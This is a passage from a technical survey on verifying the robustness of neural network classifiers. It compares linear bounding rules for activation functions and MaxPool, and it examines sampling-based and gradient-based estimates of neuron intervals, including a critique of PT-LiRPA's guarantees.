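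*Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation* (Wu and Zhang, 2021) presents DeepCert, a tool that chooses lines by comparing slopes instead of the signs of l and u. Let k = (σ(u) − σ(l))/(u − l) be the slope of the chord. If k lies between σ′(u) and σ′(l), the chord is a valid bound on one side, even if the interval straddles zero. On [−0.5, 3], for example, the chord has slope 0.164 and the sigmoid has slopes 0.235 and 0.045 at the ends, so the chord is a valid lower line. For the opposite side, DeepCert uses the tangent parallel to the chord, which touches the curve at the point d where σ′(d) = k. When the function is concave, this tangent is equally far above the curve at both ends, and any other tangent is further away at one of them, so it minimises the largest gap rather than the area. If k exceeds both end slopes, DeepCert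 uses tangents through the ends of the curve, as CROWN does. Wu and Zhang report certified radii up to 286% larger than those of earlier tools, but the typical gain is smaller.

VeriNet's minimal-area upper line also depends on the case. If the chord is valid, it is optimal, because every valid line must be at least as high at both ends. Otherwise the candidate is the tangent at the midpoint m = (l + u)/2. The area under a straight line equals the width of the interval times the line's height at m. No valid upper line can be lower than σ(m) there, and the tangent at m attains this height. It may, however, cut the curve on the left. The best line is then the leftmost valid tangent, which passes through the left end of the curve. Henriksen and Lomuscio find its touching point by iteration, starting from z₀ = u and solving

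σ′(zᵢ) = (σ(zᵢ₋₁) − σ(l))/(zᵢ₋₁ − l)

All the iterates stay to the right of the exact point, where tangents are valid, so stopping early costs some tightness but not soundness.

RobustVerifier, a tool from 2019, builds its lines from a Taylor expansion at the midpoint. To first order, this expansion is again the midpoint tangent. When the interval straddles zero, that tangent can cross the curve, so a verifier has to move it before using it as a bound.

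### The lower line of a ReLU

For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is always the chord, and only the slope of the lower line a ≥ αz is open. The gap area between this line and the function is

(α l² + (1 − α) u²)/2

The gap area is linear in α, so its minimum lies at α = 0 or α = 1. CROWN chooses the value with the smaller area, as in the previous section's example, and α = 1 if the areas are equal. Its predecessor, Fast-Lin, used α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the chord and gives a gap area of u|l|/2, between the areas at α = 0 and α = 1. In 2018 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the area rule increased the average certified radius in the maximum norm by 21% on a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer and by 26% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, but roughly doubled the computing time.

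VeriNet keeps the parallel line for ReLUs, although the VeriNet paper derives minimal-area lines for S-shaped functions. The output-range criterion always gives α = 0, the only slope for which the lower line is exact at z = l.

### Endpoint tangents and monotone networks

NeWise uses the same comparison of slopes as DeepCert, but places its tangents at the ends of the interval:

- If σ′(l) < k < σ′(u), the upper line is the chord and the lower line is the tangent at l.
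- If σ′(u) < k < σ′(l), the upper line is the tangent at u and the lower line is the chord.
- If k exceeds both slopes, the upper line is the tangent at u and the lower line is the tangent at l.

Zhang and colleagues prove that these lines are network-wise tightest under two conditions on the weights. In the first layer, all weights from the same input must have the same sign, and in later layers, no weight may be negative. All neurons then rise and fall together, so they all reach their maximum at the same corner of the box. NeWise's upper lines are exact at that corner and its lower lines are exact at the opposite one, so the outer intervals equal the real intervals in every layer.

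Few networks meet these conditions, and those that do are less accurate. The non-negative networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments classified about 90% of MNIST and 40% of CIFAR-10 correctly. Interval arithmetic would give the same exact ranges, because the maxima it adds occur at the same input in a monotone network.

The theorem also concerns the range of each class score, not the margin between two scores. For example, a network with one input x in [−0.5, 0.5] might have the scores 2σ(x) for the correct class and σ(x) + 0.3 for the other. The first score is at least 0.755 and the second at most 0.922, so the exact ranges do not prove robustness. But the margin is σ(x) − 0.3, which is at least 0.078, so the network is robust. The theorem does not apply to the margin because subtracting one score from the other introduces negative weights.

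On each of 22 non-negative sigmoid networks, NeWise gave the largest average certified radius. The gains ranged from about 2% to 96%, depending on the network and the competing rule. The abstract's headline figure of 251% is the increase in the standard deviation of the radii across images, from 0.0008 to 0.0027 on a tanh network, not in the average radius.

### How each line moves when the interval is too wide

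An overestimated interval moves these lines by very different amounts. Xue and colleagues illustrate this with drawings for four of the rules. For a sigmoid neuron with the real interval [1, 2] and the outer interval [0, 4], the table shows where each upper line touches the curve and the gap area over the real interval.

| Line | Touches at, for [1, 2] | Touches at, for [0, 4] | Area, for [1, 2] | Area, for [0, 4] |
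|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint tangent (CROWN, VeriNet) | 1.5 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Tangent parallel to the chord (DeepCert) | 1.49 | 1.81 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Tangent at the right end (NeWise) | 2 | 4 | 0.015 | 0.124 |
| Lower chord (all three rules) | both ends | both ends | 0.008 | 0.133 |

The midpoint tangent moves by half the difference between the excess on the right and the excess on the left, so it stays in place if the two are equal. RobustVerifier's expansion point moves the same way. The parallel tangent depends on the average slope and moves little when the interval extends into the flat part of the curve. NeWise's upper tangent moves by the whole excess on the right and does not move with excess on the left. The chord on the other side becomes looser in every case.

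For intervals that straddle zero, CROWN's upper line, and usually DeepCert's and VeriNet's, depends only on the left end. When the outer interval widens from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2], the point where the line touches the curve moves from 0.49 to 0.92, and the gap area over [−1, 1] grows from 0.009 to 0.055. NeWise's line, the right-end tangent from the previous section's table, is looser on both intervals.

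Under the area rule for ReLUs, using an outer interval instead of the real one either leaves the lower line unchanged or switches its slope α between 0 and 1. For example, a neuron with the real interval [−1, 1.2] should get α = 1, but the outer interval [−2, 1.5] gives it α = 0. The lower line is then 1.2 too low at z = 1.2, where α = 1 would have been exact.

In *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022) run the network on the unperturbed image and draw the tangent at the pre-activation they observe, provided that the tangent is a valid bound. This pre-activation always lies in the real interval. A wider outer interval affects the line only if it makes the tangent invalid, in which case their rule switches to a chord or a tangent through an end of the curve. They report larger radii than both VeriNet and DeepCert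 in 97% of their comparisons.

### No neuron-wise rule wins on every network

Zhang and colleagues compared DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier on 20 sigmoid networks from public benchmarks, with between 160 and 17,110 neurons, using the average certified radius over 100 random images for each network. VeriNet had the largest average on 13 networks and DeepCert on 7. RobustVerifier had the smallest on all 20. The averages for VeriNet and DeepCert never differed by more than 3%, and some differ only in the last published digit, so the count of 13 to 7 is weak evidence that VeriNet is better.

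The differences are larger when NeWise is included. It gave the largest radius on all 11 convolutional networks among the 20, and on one with eight layers its radius was 35% larger than VeriNet's. On the 9 fully connected networks, its radii were 5% to 12% smaller than those of DeepCert and VeriNet. Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may be closer to monotone because their neurons share weights, but did not test this.

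VeriNet and DeepCert can also differ more than they did in that comparison. Xiao and colleagues found VeriNet ahead in 78% of their cases, but DeepCert's radius was 19% larger on one six-layer convolutional network for MNIST.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the outer intervals through two networks with five hidden layers. VeriNet's intervals were mostly narrower than DeepCert's on the network where VeriNet had the larger radius, and mostly wider on the other. This is consistent with the feedback between lines and intervals, but it covers only two networks and doesn't show how to predict which rule will do better.

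### Why the best set of lines is hard to find

With one hidden layer, finding the best lines is a convex problem. The first-layer intervals are exact, and the slopes and intercepts of all valid lines form a convex set. For a fixed input, the bound is linear in the slopes and intercepts, so its minimum over the box is a concave function of them. Any local maximum of a concave function on a convex set is also a global maximum. Zhang and colleagues search for this maximum by taking gradient steps on the tangent points, and this gave them the bound of 0.307.

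A second hidden layer breaks this structure in two ways. Back-substitution multiplies the slopes of the second layer by those of the first, and a product of two variables is neither convex nor concave. The lines in the first layer also determine the outer intervals of the second, and so which lines are valid there. Gradient steps can then end at a choice of lines that no small change improves, even though a different combination would give a tighter bound. Lyu and colleagues showed that finding the tightest bound for even a single neuron in a deeper layer is a non-convex problem.

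### Choosing lines by optimisation

A verifier can still improve its lines without finding the best ones. α-CROWN, introduced in 2021, treats the slope α of each ReLU's lower line as a variable. It computes a bound by back-substitution and uses the bound's gradient to adjust the slopes, moving any slope that leaves [0, 1] back to the nearest endpoint. Every slope in this range gives a valid line, so the verifier can stop at any step and still have a sound bound.

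The small ReLU network from the first section shows the effect. Its second-layer pre-activation is z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 1, and with lower slopes α₁ and α₂ the bound is

z₃ ≥ (α₁ + α₂)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂ − 1 ≥ −1 − 2 max(α₁, α₂)

Both first-layer intervals are [−2, 2], so the two gap areas are equal. CROWN's rule for this tie sets both slopes to 1, which gives a lower bound of −3. Gradient steps reduce the larger slope until both slopes reach 0, where the lower bound is exactly −1, the true minimum.

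For curved functions, the parameter to optimise can be the tangent point instead of the slope. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) does this for the sine, using a binary search to find the range of valid tangent points and then optimising within it. Similarly, Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, derive lines that rotate smoothly around the sigmoid as a parameter changes. A wide outer interval still limits this optimisation because it leaves fewer valid tangents. For the sigmoid's upper line, the tangent point can be anywhere from 0.49 to the right end of the interval if the left end l is −1, but only from 0.92 if l = −2. No optimiser can use the steeper tangents between 0.49 and 0.92 while l stays at −2.

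In *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024), König, Zhang and colleagues search over only two numbers, s and ψ, for the whole network. Each upper tangent starts at the point s, and the verifier repeatedly multiplies the tangent point by ψ until the line is valid. Lower tangents work the same way on the negative side. For each image, a general-purpose configuration tool called SMAC tries 150 pairs (s, ψ) and keeps the pair that gives the best bound on the margin. If a neuron's interval lies entirely to the right of zero, the tangent at s is already valid, so the tangent point stays at s however wide the interval is.

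König and colleagues compared this search over two shared numbers with CROWN on the first 100 test images, for 16 combinations of network and ε. On sigmoid networks, CROWN also used slope optimisation. They report that the margin bound improved by 25% on average, but the average is about 14% without one combination that gained 184%. The number of proofs rose from 252 to 260 out of 1,600 attempts. The search improved even on optimised slopes, which suggests that gradient steps had not found the best lines.

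### Bounds for MaxPool

Many convolutional networks contain MaxPool functions, which output the largest of several inputs. A linear bound on MaxPool is a plane or hyperplane over a box of possible inputs, so the gap is measured as a volume instead of an area. In *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (CVPR 2025), Xiao, Chen and colleagues describe their tool Ti-Lin as the first with provably minimal-volume bounds for MaxPool.

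VeriNet's midpoint argument also applies to the maximum of several inputs. The volume under a linear function on a box equals the box's volume times the function's height at the centre, so the best upper bound is lowest at the centre and the best lower bound is highest there. For the lower bound, this means taking the input whose interval has the largest midpoint, because the maximum is never smaller than that input and equals it at the centre.

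The upper bound is not always unique. For two inputs x and y that both range over [−1, 1], every plane 1 + c(x + y) with c between 0 and 1 is valid. These planes all have the same height at the centre, so the verifier cannot use volume alone to choose the one that best suits the rest of the network.

Overestimated intervals can also change which input the lower bound uses. If the real intervals are [0, 2] for x and [0.5, 1] for y, the rule picks x because its midpoint is larger. If the outer interval of y is [0.5, 2], the rule picks y instead, which lowers the bound by up to 1.5, reached when x is 2 and y is 0.5.

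Xiao and colleagues report that Ti-Lin gains up to 78.6% in certified accuracy at almost the same running time as the fastest competing tool. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a verifier proves both robust and correctly classified. The minimal-volume criterion still applies to each neuron separately. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) introduces MaxLin, which instead optimises tightness over a block of the network, and reports better output intervals than Ti-Lin's.

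## Estimating the real interval by sampling

A verifier can approximate a neuron's real interval from inside by running the network on inputs sampled from the region and recording the neuron's pre-activations.

### The Monte Carlo algorithm

Xue and colleagues describe the simplest version, a Monte Carlo algorithm with three steps:

1. Draw n inputs at random from the box around the original image.
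2. Run the network on each input and note the pre-activation of every hidden neuron.
3. For every neuron, keep the smallest and the largest value.

The interval between these two values is an inner interval, because every recorded value comes from an input in the region and so lies in the real interval. This holds however the verifier picks inputs from the region. Further draws can widen the inner interval, but not beyond the real one.

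One run of the network uses each weight once, so with kᵢ neurons in layer i, n draws take about n Σ kᵢkᵢ₋₁ multiplications. For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, one draw takes 1.85 million. Back-substitution needs about 1.6 billion to bound the second layer of the same network, so roughly 900 draws take as much computation as those outer intervals. Each draw also gives a value for every neuron, whereas a gradient search must be run separately for each one. Xue and colleagues accordingly say that sampling takes less computation than their other method but is less precise.

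Sampling works well on the small ReLU network from the first section, whose second-layer pre-activation z₃ has the real interval [−1, 1]. The value −1 occurs on a quarter of the box, wherever both first-layer neurons are off, so a few draws find it. The value 1 occurs only along the edge x₁ = 1, but values close to it are common. The largest of 1,000 draws falls short of 1 by about 0.004 on average, while the upper bound from back-substitution is too high by 1.

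### How much of the range random draws reach

That network has two inputs, but an image has hundreds or thousands. We can calculate the effect of dimension for a first-layer neuron, because the formula from the first section gives its real interval exactly. Suppose the neuron takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as input and all its weights have the same absolute value w. Its pre-activation can move by up to 784wε in either direction from its value on the original image.

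A uniform draw changes each pixel by an independent amount with standard deviation ε/√3. The pre-activation therefore has standard deviation wε√(784/3) and is close to normally distributed. The largest of 1,000 normal draws lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average. As a share of the real half-width, this is

3.24 · wε√(784/3) / (784wε) = 3.24/√(3·784) ≈ 0.067

With 1,000 draws, the sampled maximum gets only about 7% of the way to the upper end. With 10,000 draws, the average maximum is 3.85 standard deviations, or 8% of the way. To reach the upper end, every pixel would have to change by the full ε in the right direction, but in a random draw about half of them change in the wrong direction. The probability that one draw gets halfway is below 10⁻¹²⁷. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, 1,000 draws get 3.4% of the way.

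These figures are calculated for an idealised neuron, not measured on a trained network. If the weights differ in size, 1/√784 becomes ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁, the Euclidean length of the weight vector divided by the sum of its absolute entries. With normally distributed weights, coverage is about 8% instead of 7%. If one pixel carries almost all the weight, 1,000 draws cover nearly the whole range. In deeper layers, the calculation applies approximately where the network is nearly linear over the box, with the gradient replacing the weights. Where the network is strongly nonlinear, coverage could be better or worse.

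Sampling only the corners of the box, where every pixel changes by exactly ε up or down, increases the standard deviation by a factor of √3 and raises the coverage in the example from 7% to 12%.

### Covering probability and covering range

A sample of this size does give a strong bound on the probability of larger values. Wilks showed in 1942 how to calculate such a bound without knowing the distribution. Suppose a random pre-activation is below q with probability R. The largest of n draws is then below q with probability Rⁿ, because all n draws must be below q. So with confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at most a fraction 1 − R of the probability lies above the largest value seen. For 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, this fraction is 0.3%.

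In the 784-pixel example, this 0.3% of the probability is spread over 93% of the distance from the centre to the upper end. A new random input will almost certainly produce a value inside the sampled interval, but the verifier has to account for the largest value any input can produce.

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, turn Wilks's result into a rule for the sample size. For confidence ψ they require

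n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln R

which comes to 4,603 draws for ψ = 99% and R = 99.9%. They apply the rule to the whole interval between the smallest and largest draw, although it accounts for only one end. The probability that such an interval contains less than a fraction R is nRⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1)Rⁿ. With 4,603 draws, the confidence is therefore 94%, and reaching 99% takes about 6,640. This is easy to correct, but no number of draws turns a statement about probability into one about range without some further assumption about the network.

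### Guarantees from a Lipschitz constant

One such assumption is that the pre-activation z has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that moving the input by a distance r changes z by at most Lr. Any draw within distance Δ/L of the minimising input then gives a value within Δ of the true minimum. The probability that the sample minimum is this accurate is therefore at least the probability that the sample contains such a draw.

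This question is a special case of reachability analysis, the study of which outputs or states a system can reach from a set of inputs. In *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, Lew and Pavone (2020) run a system on random inputs and take the convex hull of the results, the smallest convex set that contains them. For a single neuron, this is the interval between the smallest and largest sampled values. They prove that the hull converges to the convex hull of the true reachable set as the number of samples goes to infinity, provided that samples land near every reachable point with positive probability. The proof gives no rate of convergence, and they acknowledge that for some systems the estimate always lies inside the true set. In a spacecraft planning example, they therefore use the method to discard infeasible routes quickly, not to certify that a route is safe. They also propose moving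 the samples outwards along gradients to speed up convergence.

Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, add a guarantee for finite samples. They pad the hull by a fixed distance η. The proof covers the boundary of the input set with small balls of radius η/(2L). If every ball contains a draw, then every boundary input is within η/L of one, so its output is within η of a sampled output and the padded hull contains it. The probability that this fails is at most

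D(1 − Λ)ᴹ

where D is the number of balls, Λ is the smallest probability that a draw lands within η/(2L) of a given boundary input, and M is the number of draws. The proof also assumes that the boundary of the reachable set comes from the boundary of the input set.

The bound is useful for systems with a few inputs, such as the neural network controller that Lew and colleagues test it on. On images, the balls are far too small for any practical number of samples to hit a given one. Even a ball of radius ε fills only about 10⁻⁸⁸⁹ of a 784-dimensional box that extends ε in each direction. Marzari and colleagues derive a similar Lipschitz bound and note that it is too loose to be informative when the dimension or the Lipschitz constant is large.

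### Extreme value estimates

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, instead assumes a shape for the distribution near its end. Suppose that the probability of a pre-activation within δ of the true minimum l* shrinks like δᵃ as δ goes to zero. The distance between the two smallest draws, Y₁ and Y₂, then indicates how far below Y₁ the minimum may lie. Marzari and colleagues take a 1981 result by de Haan and move the lower end of the sampled interval to

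Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁)/((1 − p)⁻ᵃ − 1)

where p is the accepted probability of error. They estimate the exponent as

a ≈ log ν / log((Y_ν − Y₃)/(Y₃ − Y₂))

where Y_ν is the ν-th smallest draw. The upper end works the same way.

The exponent in the first formula should apparently be −1/a. Under the assumed law, the ratio (Y₁ − l*)/(Y₂ − l*), raised to the power a, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so l* lies within (Y₂ − Y₁)/((1 − p)^(−1/a) − 1) of Y₁ with probability 1 − p. If the exponent is −a instead, the probability is (1 − p)^(a²). The two exponents are equal when a = 1, but for p = 1% the confidence falls from 99% to 91% when a = 3 and to 78% when a = 5.

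A second difficulty is that the law holds only close to the minimum. A linear function of d inputs with non-zero weights has its minimum over a box at a corner, and the inputs where the function is within δ of that minimum fill a volume proportional to δᵈ, so the correct exponent for the 784-pixel neuron is 784. But no draw comes near that corner, so the sample looks normally distributed, and the estimator typically gives an exponent of about 3. With 350,000 draws and p = 1%, the published formula is supposed to give an interval that contains the real one with 99% confidence, but on average it extends the sampled interval only from about 10% of the real half-width to about a quarter of it.

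Marzari and colleagues set ν to n^0.85 because the computed widening is small and stable there. The theory requires ν to be a vanishing fraction of the sample, but at 350,000 draws, ν is about 51,600, or 15% of the sample. Minimising the widening, which they call the "estimation error", is also a problematic criterion, because the widening is supposed to protect against missing the true minimum. A smaller widening does not mean that the sampled minimum is closer to the true one.

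Weng and colleagues had already applied extreme value theory to neural networks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced a robustness score called CLEVER. If the classification margin never changes by more than L per unit of distance, a misclassified input must be at least margin/L away from the original image. CLEVER estimates L by fitting a distribution to the largest sampled gradients, without using linear relaxation. Lew and Pavone point out that sampled Lipschitz estimates like this are not guaranteed to be upper bounds. If the estimate of L is too low, the estimated distance is too large.

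Such an estimate can fail even for a network with one input. Let x range over [−1, 1], let the hidden neuron output a = max(0, 1000x − 998), and let the margin be 1 − a. The margin is 1 on 99.9% of the region and falls to −1 at x = 1. There is a 90% probability that 100 random draws all miss the steep part. Every sampled slope is then zero, and a curve fitted to these zeros cannot recover the slope of 1,000. The score would imply that no perturbation changes the classification, although x = 1 does. Widening an interval by the gap between sampled margins also fails, because every sampled margin is 1 and the gap is therefore zero.

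### Replacing the outer interval with a sampled one

Marzari and colleagues use sampled intervals in place of outer ones. Their method is called PT-LiRPA, after LiRPA, a common name for verifiers based on linear relaxation. It first runs an attack, and if the attack finds no misclassified input, it continues as follows:

1. Draw inputs from the region and record the smallest and largest pre-activation of every neuron.
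2. Optionally widen each interval with the extreme value formula.
3. Draw the activation functions' linear bounds on these intervals and compute the output bound by back-substitution.
4. If the bound is inconclusive, split the problem and repeat the sampling on each part.

Their worked example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, and one output with an exact minimum of −33. For one second-layer neuron, interval arithmetic gives [−36, 28], while the real interval is [−36, 22]. The lower bound on the output changes with the intervals as follows:

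| Intervals used for the lines | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −42 |
| Real intervals | −34.55 |
| 10,000 draws, not widened | −34.4 |
| 10,000 draws, widened | −34.91 |

The value for the real intervals is calculated with the same rule for the lines. Sampling gives almost all the benefit of knowing the intervals exactly. Without widening, it gives a slightly higher bound than the real intervals, because the lines no longer hold on the whole region. That bound happens to be true, but the verifier hasn't proved it.

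Lines that hold only on an inner interval can lead to a false proof, as the first section showed. With 100 draws, this would probably happen in the one-input network above, because the hidden neuron would be off at every sampled input. The exact first-layer formula would prevent the error there, but deeper layers have no such formula.

False proofs are less common than the poor coverage of sampling in high dimensions might suggest. The last step of back-substitution minimizes a linear function over the entire box, not just the sampled inputs. If every ReLU's input keeps the same sign throughout the region, a single sample is enough to identify the correct linear pieces, and the output bound is exact. The bound can be wrong only if some neurons leave their sampled intervals, and even then the effect on the output can be smaller than the slack elsewhere in the relaxation.

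### What PT-LiRPA guarantees

Marzari and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. The first uses Wilks's result and does not widen the intervals. At every input for which all m neurons stay within their sampled intervals, the linear bounds hold, and so does the bound on the output. To make this true for a fraction R of the region with confidence ψ, each neuron needs

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m)

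draws. With 1,024 neurons, R = 99.9% and ψ = 99%, this is about 12 million draws per neuron. The 350,000 draws used in the main experiments support an R of about 97%. Even the worked example, with its four hidden neurons, would need about 24,000 draws per neuron by this formula instead of 10,000.

A verifier can get a stronger guarantee of this kind without linear bounds by running the network on random inputs and checking the margin. If the margin is positive on all 350,000 draws, Wilks's one-sided result implies with 99% confidence that it is positive on at least 99.998% of the region. The relaxation is therefore worth computing only if it provides information about the inputs that sampling misses.

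The second guarantee is meant to cover every input. If each end of each widened interval is wrong with probability at most p, then all 2m ends are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp. This follows from the union bound, which adds up the error probabilities and doesn't require the neurons to be independent. The guarantee does assume that the extreme value law holds at every neuron, and the underlying result assumes a smooth function, which a ReLU network is not. For ReLU networks, Marzari and colleagues suggest fixing the linear piece of every ReLU and discarding draws that violate this choice. With hundreds of ReLUs fixed, few draws would remain.

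The confidence reported for the experiments is hard to reconcile with the formula. Marzari and colleagues set p to 1% per neuron when they measure the size of the widening, and state that this ensures 99% confidence in the final results. But for 1,024 neurons, 1 − 2mp is about −19.5, which guarantees nothing. For the comparison of certified radii, they state that 1 − 2mp is at least 99%, which requires p to be at most about 5 in a million. With an exponent of 3, the formula then moves each end outwards by nearly 70,000 times the gap between the two most extreme draws. Even with an exponent of 784, both ends of the 784-pixel neuron's interval would lie outside the real one. Intervals this wide would give looser bounds than ordinary CROWN, yet the reported radii are much larger. It therefore seems unlikely that the experiments applied the widening at the stated confidence.

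Branch and bound adds another source of error. PT-LiRPA samples again in each part of a split problem, and a proof requires the intervals to be correct in every part. With k parts, the union bound gives a probability of at least 1 − 2mpk that they all are, but the algorithm reports 1 − 2mp however many times it splits.

### Results with sampled intervals

For one perturbed MNIST image and a ReLU network, Marzari and colleagues computed the exact ranges of all ten outputs by mixed-integer programming, which is slow. The ranges from α-CROWN were 39% too wide on average, compared with 16% when α-CROWN used sampled intervals. All ten ranges computed with sampled intervals contained the exact range. This is the best evidence that sampling can tighten bounds without making them false, though it comes from a single image.

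They then compared average certified radii over ten images on each of seven networks, using 350,000 draws. The sampled intervals increased CROWN's radius by a factor of 1.6 on the shallowest MNIST network and 3.6 on a five-layer CIFAR-10 network, where it rose from 0.0024 to 0.0087. For α-CROWN and newer relatives on the shallowest MNIST network, the factor was at least 1.5, and it shrank as the original bounds became tighter. A radius from sampled intervals is not strictly a certified radius, because the verifier may have classified a network as robust where it is not. The paper reports no exact radii for comparison.

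The experiments compared PT-LiRPA with two other probabilistic methods, PROVEN and randomized smoothing. PROVEN combines linear bounds with probability inequalities for random inputs. Randomized smoothing adds noise to the input and certifies the resulting smoothed classifier, which is a different function from the original network. PT-LiRPA had the largest radius on six of the seven networks. The exception was a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, where randomized smoothing reached 0.0063 and PT-LiRPA 0.0047.

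The last experiment added sampled intervals to α,β-CROWN on four benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2022 and 2023. The table's third column shows what the calculation for a linear neuron with equal weights gives for 350,000 draws.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Share of half-width reached | Unknown, without → with sampling | Time in seconds, without → with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 99.8% | 0 → 0 | 90 → 92 |
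| ACAS Xu aircraft advisories, one property | 5 | 93% | 0 → 0 | 26 → 16 |
| CIFAR-10 with bias-field changes | 16 | 63% | 2 → 0 | 1,554 → 409 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 2.8% | 6 → 0 | 1,430 → 426 |

On the two benchmarks with the fewest inputs, the sound verifier had already solved every case, and PT-LiRPA gave the same number of safe and unsafe verdicts. On the other two, PT-LiRPA declared eight more cases safe. No sound verifier in the experiment confirmed these eight. Six are on TinyImageNet, where the calculation suggests that random draws cover the least.

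Marzari and colleagues justify their sample size by showing that intervals on the bias-field benchmark hardly change between 300,000 and 350,000 draws. But the largest value in a sample grows so slowly at this scale that it looks stable even when it is far from the real maximum. For the 784-pixel neuron, the same increase moves the sample maximum by less than 0.1% of the real half-width, while about 90% of the half-width remains uncovered.

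The reported sampling time also looks too low. For the shallowest MNIST network, the paper gives about a millisecond for each set of 350,000 draws. Multiplying that many inputs by the first layer's 784-by-1,024 weight matrix alone takes about 280 billion multiplications, more than the graphics card in the experiments can perform in a millisecond. The timing may have stopped before the card finished. Tens of milliseconds would be more realistic, and still short compared with the whole verification.

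### The objection that adversarial inputs are rare

Verification exists largely because attacks find misclassified inputs that random testing misses. These inputs can fill a tiny part of the region. Suppose the margin is a linear function of 784 pixels with equal-sized weights, and it reaches zero halfway to its worst value. By the calculation above, fewer than one input in 10¹²⁷ is misclassified. Any feasible number of random draws would make the network look robust, but an attacker who changes each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient would succeed at once. Lew and colleagues raise the same concern about sampling in general, which cannot rule out edge cases that the sample missed.

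Marzari and colleagues reply that worst-case verification counts a whole region as unsafe whether it contains a single misclassified input, perhaps with one changed pixel, or a large block of them. An estimate of how likely a violation is can therefore be more informative, especially when a sound verifier runs out of time. They present their method as a complement to sound verification in such cases. The attack at the start is meant to find violations that random sampling would miss.

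The reply is convincing when perturbations arise by chance, for example from sensor noise, and the sampling distribution resembles that noise. The fraction of safe inputs offers little protection against an attacker, who can deliberately choose unlikely inputs. The initial attack helps, but its failure to find a violation does not prove that none exists. Protection against an attacker therefore depends on the second guarantee, which covers every input in the region but relies on extreme value estimates that are least reliable in high dimension. A verifier can avoid relying on these estimates if it requires every line to hold on the outer interval and uses the sampled interval only to choose among the valid lines.

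## Estimating the real interval by following gradients

Random draws cover little of a neuron's real interval on images, because about half the pixels in each draw change in the wrong direction. The gradient of the pre-activation gives the right direction for each pixel, at least near the input where the verifier computes it.

### One step for one neuron

Xue and colleagues use the gradient in their second algorithm, which treats each hidden neuron separately. For a neuron with pre-activation z(x), it works as follows:

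1. Compute the gradient of z at the original image x₀ and keep only the sign of each entry. This gives a vector η with entries +1, −1 or 0.
2. Form the two inputs x₀ − aη and x₀ + aη, where a is the step length.
3. Move any pixel that has left the region back to the region's edge (clipping).
4. Run the network on both inputs. The first gives the lower end of the inner interval and the second gives the upper end.

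This is the fast gradient sign method, a well-known attack, applied to a hidden neuron instead of a class score. Keeping only the signs suits a box because a linear function is largest at the corner where every pixel has moved by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, however small the weight. Clipping changes nothing if a is at most ε and the region is the whole box around x₀. It matters when the region also excludes impossible pixel values, or when the search starts somewhere other than the centre.

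For an affine neuron, z = w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere, so the two inputs give

z(x₀ ± aη) = w·x₀ + b ± a‖w‖₁

With a = ε, these are the exact ends of the real interval from the first section. With a = 0.45ε, they lie 45% of the way from the centre to the ends. Even the shorter step does much better than the 7% that 1,000 random draws reach for 784 equally weighted pixels. (In tests, Xue and colleagues nevertheless got their best results with steps of about 0.45ε.)

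### When the gradient changes sign

A full step can still come close to the ends of the real interval for deeper neurons, which are not affine. In the sigmoid network from the second section, both inputs range over [−1, 1], and at the centre the gradients of x₅ and x₆ are positive in both inputs. A full step therefore goes to the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1). For x₅, these corners give the exact ends of the real interval. For x₆, they give [−0.262, 1.262], while the real interval is [−0.266, 1.266]. The step overshoots the maximum of x₆, which is near (0.78, 1), because the gradient with respect to x₁ turns negative before the corner.

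The error can be much larger. Let a network have one input x in [−1, 1], with x₀ = 0, and a second-layer neuron with the pre-activation

z = max(0, 0.25 − x) + 2 max(0, x − 0.25)

As x increases, z falls from 1.25 at x = −1 to 0 at x = 0.25, then rises to 1.5 at x = 1. The real interval is [0, 1.5]. At the centre, the slope is −1, so the algorithm steps right to find the minimum and left to find the maximum. With a full step, it records 1.5 as the lower end and 1.25 as the upper end. This is not a valid interval, because the lower end exceeds the upper end.

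An implementation can avoid this by keeping the smallest and largest of all the values it computes, including z(x₀) = 0.25. The result, [0.25, 1.5], still misses the minimum. A step of 0.25 would find the minimum, but the largest value it finds is 0.5. No single step length finds both ends. Xue and colleagues describe the ends their algorithm computes as locally optimal, but one step does not guarantee this.

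### Repeated steps and better starting points

A stronger search takes several shorter steps and computes the gradient again after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + s · sign ∇z(xₜ))

To search for the minimum, it subtracts the step instead. This is projected gradient descent, the standard way to strengthen the one-step attack. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) uses steps of ε/4, typically 20 of them, when training networks on attacked inputs.

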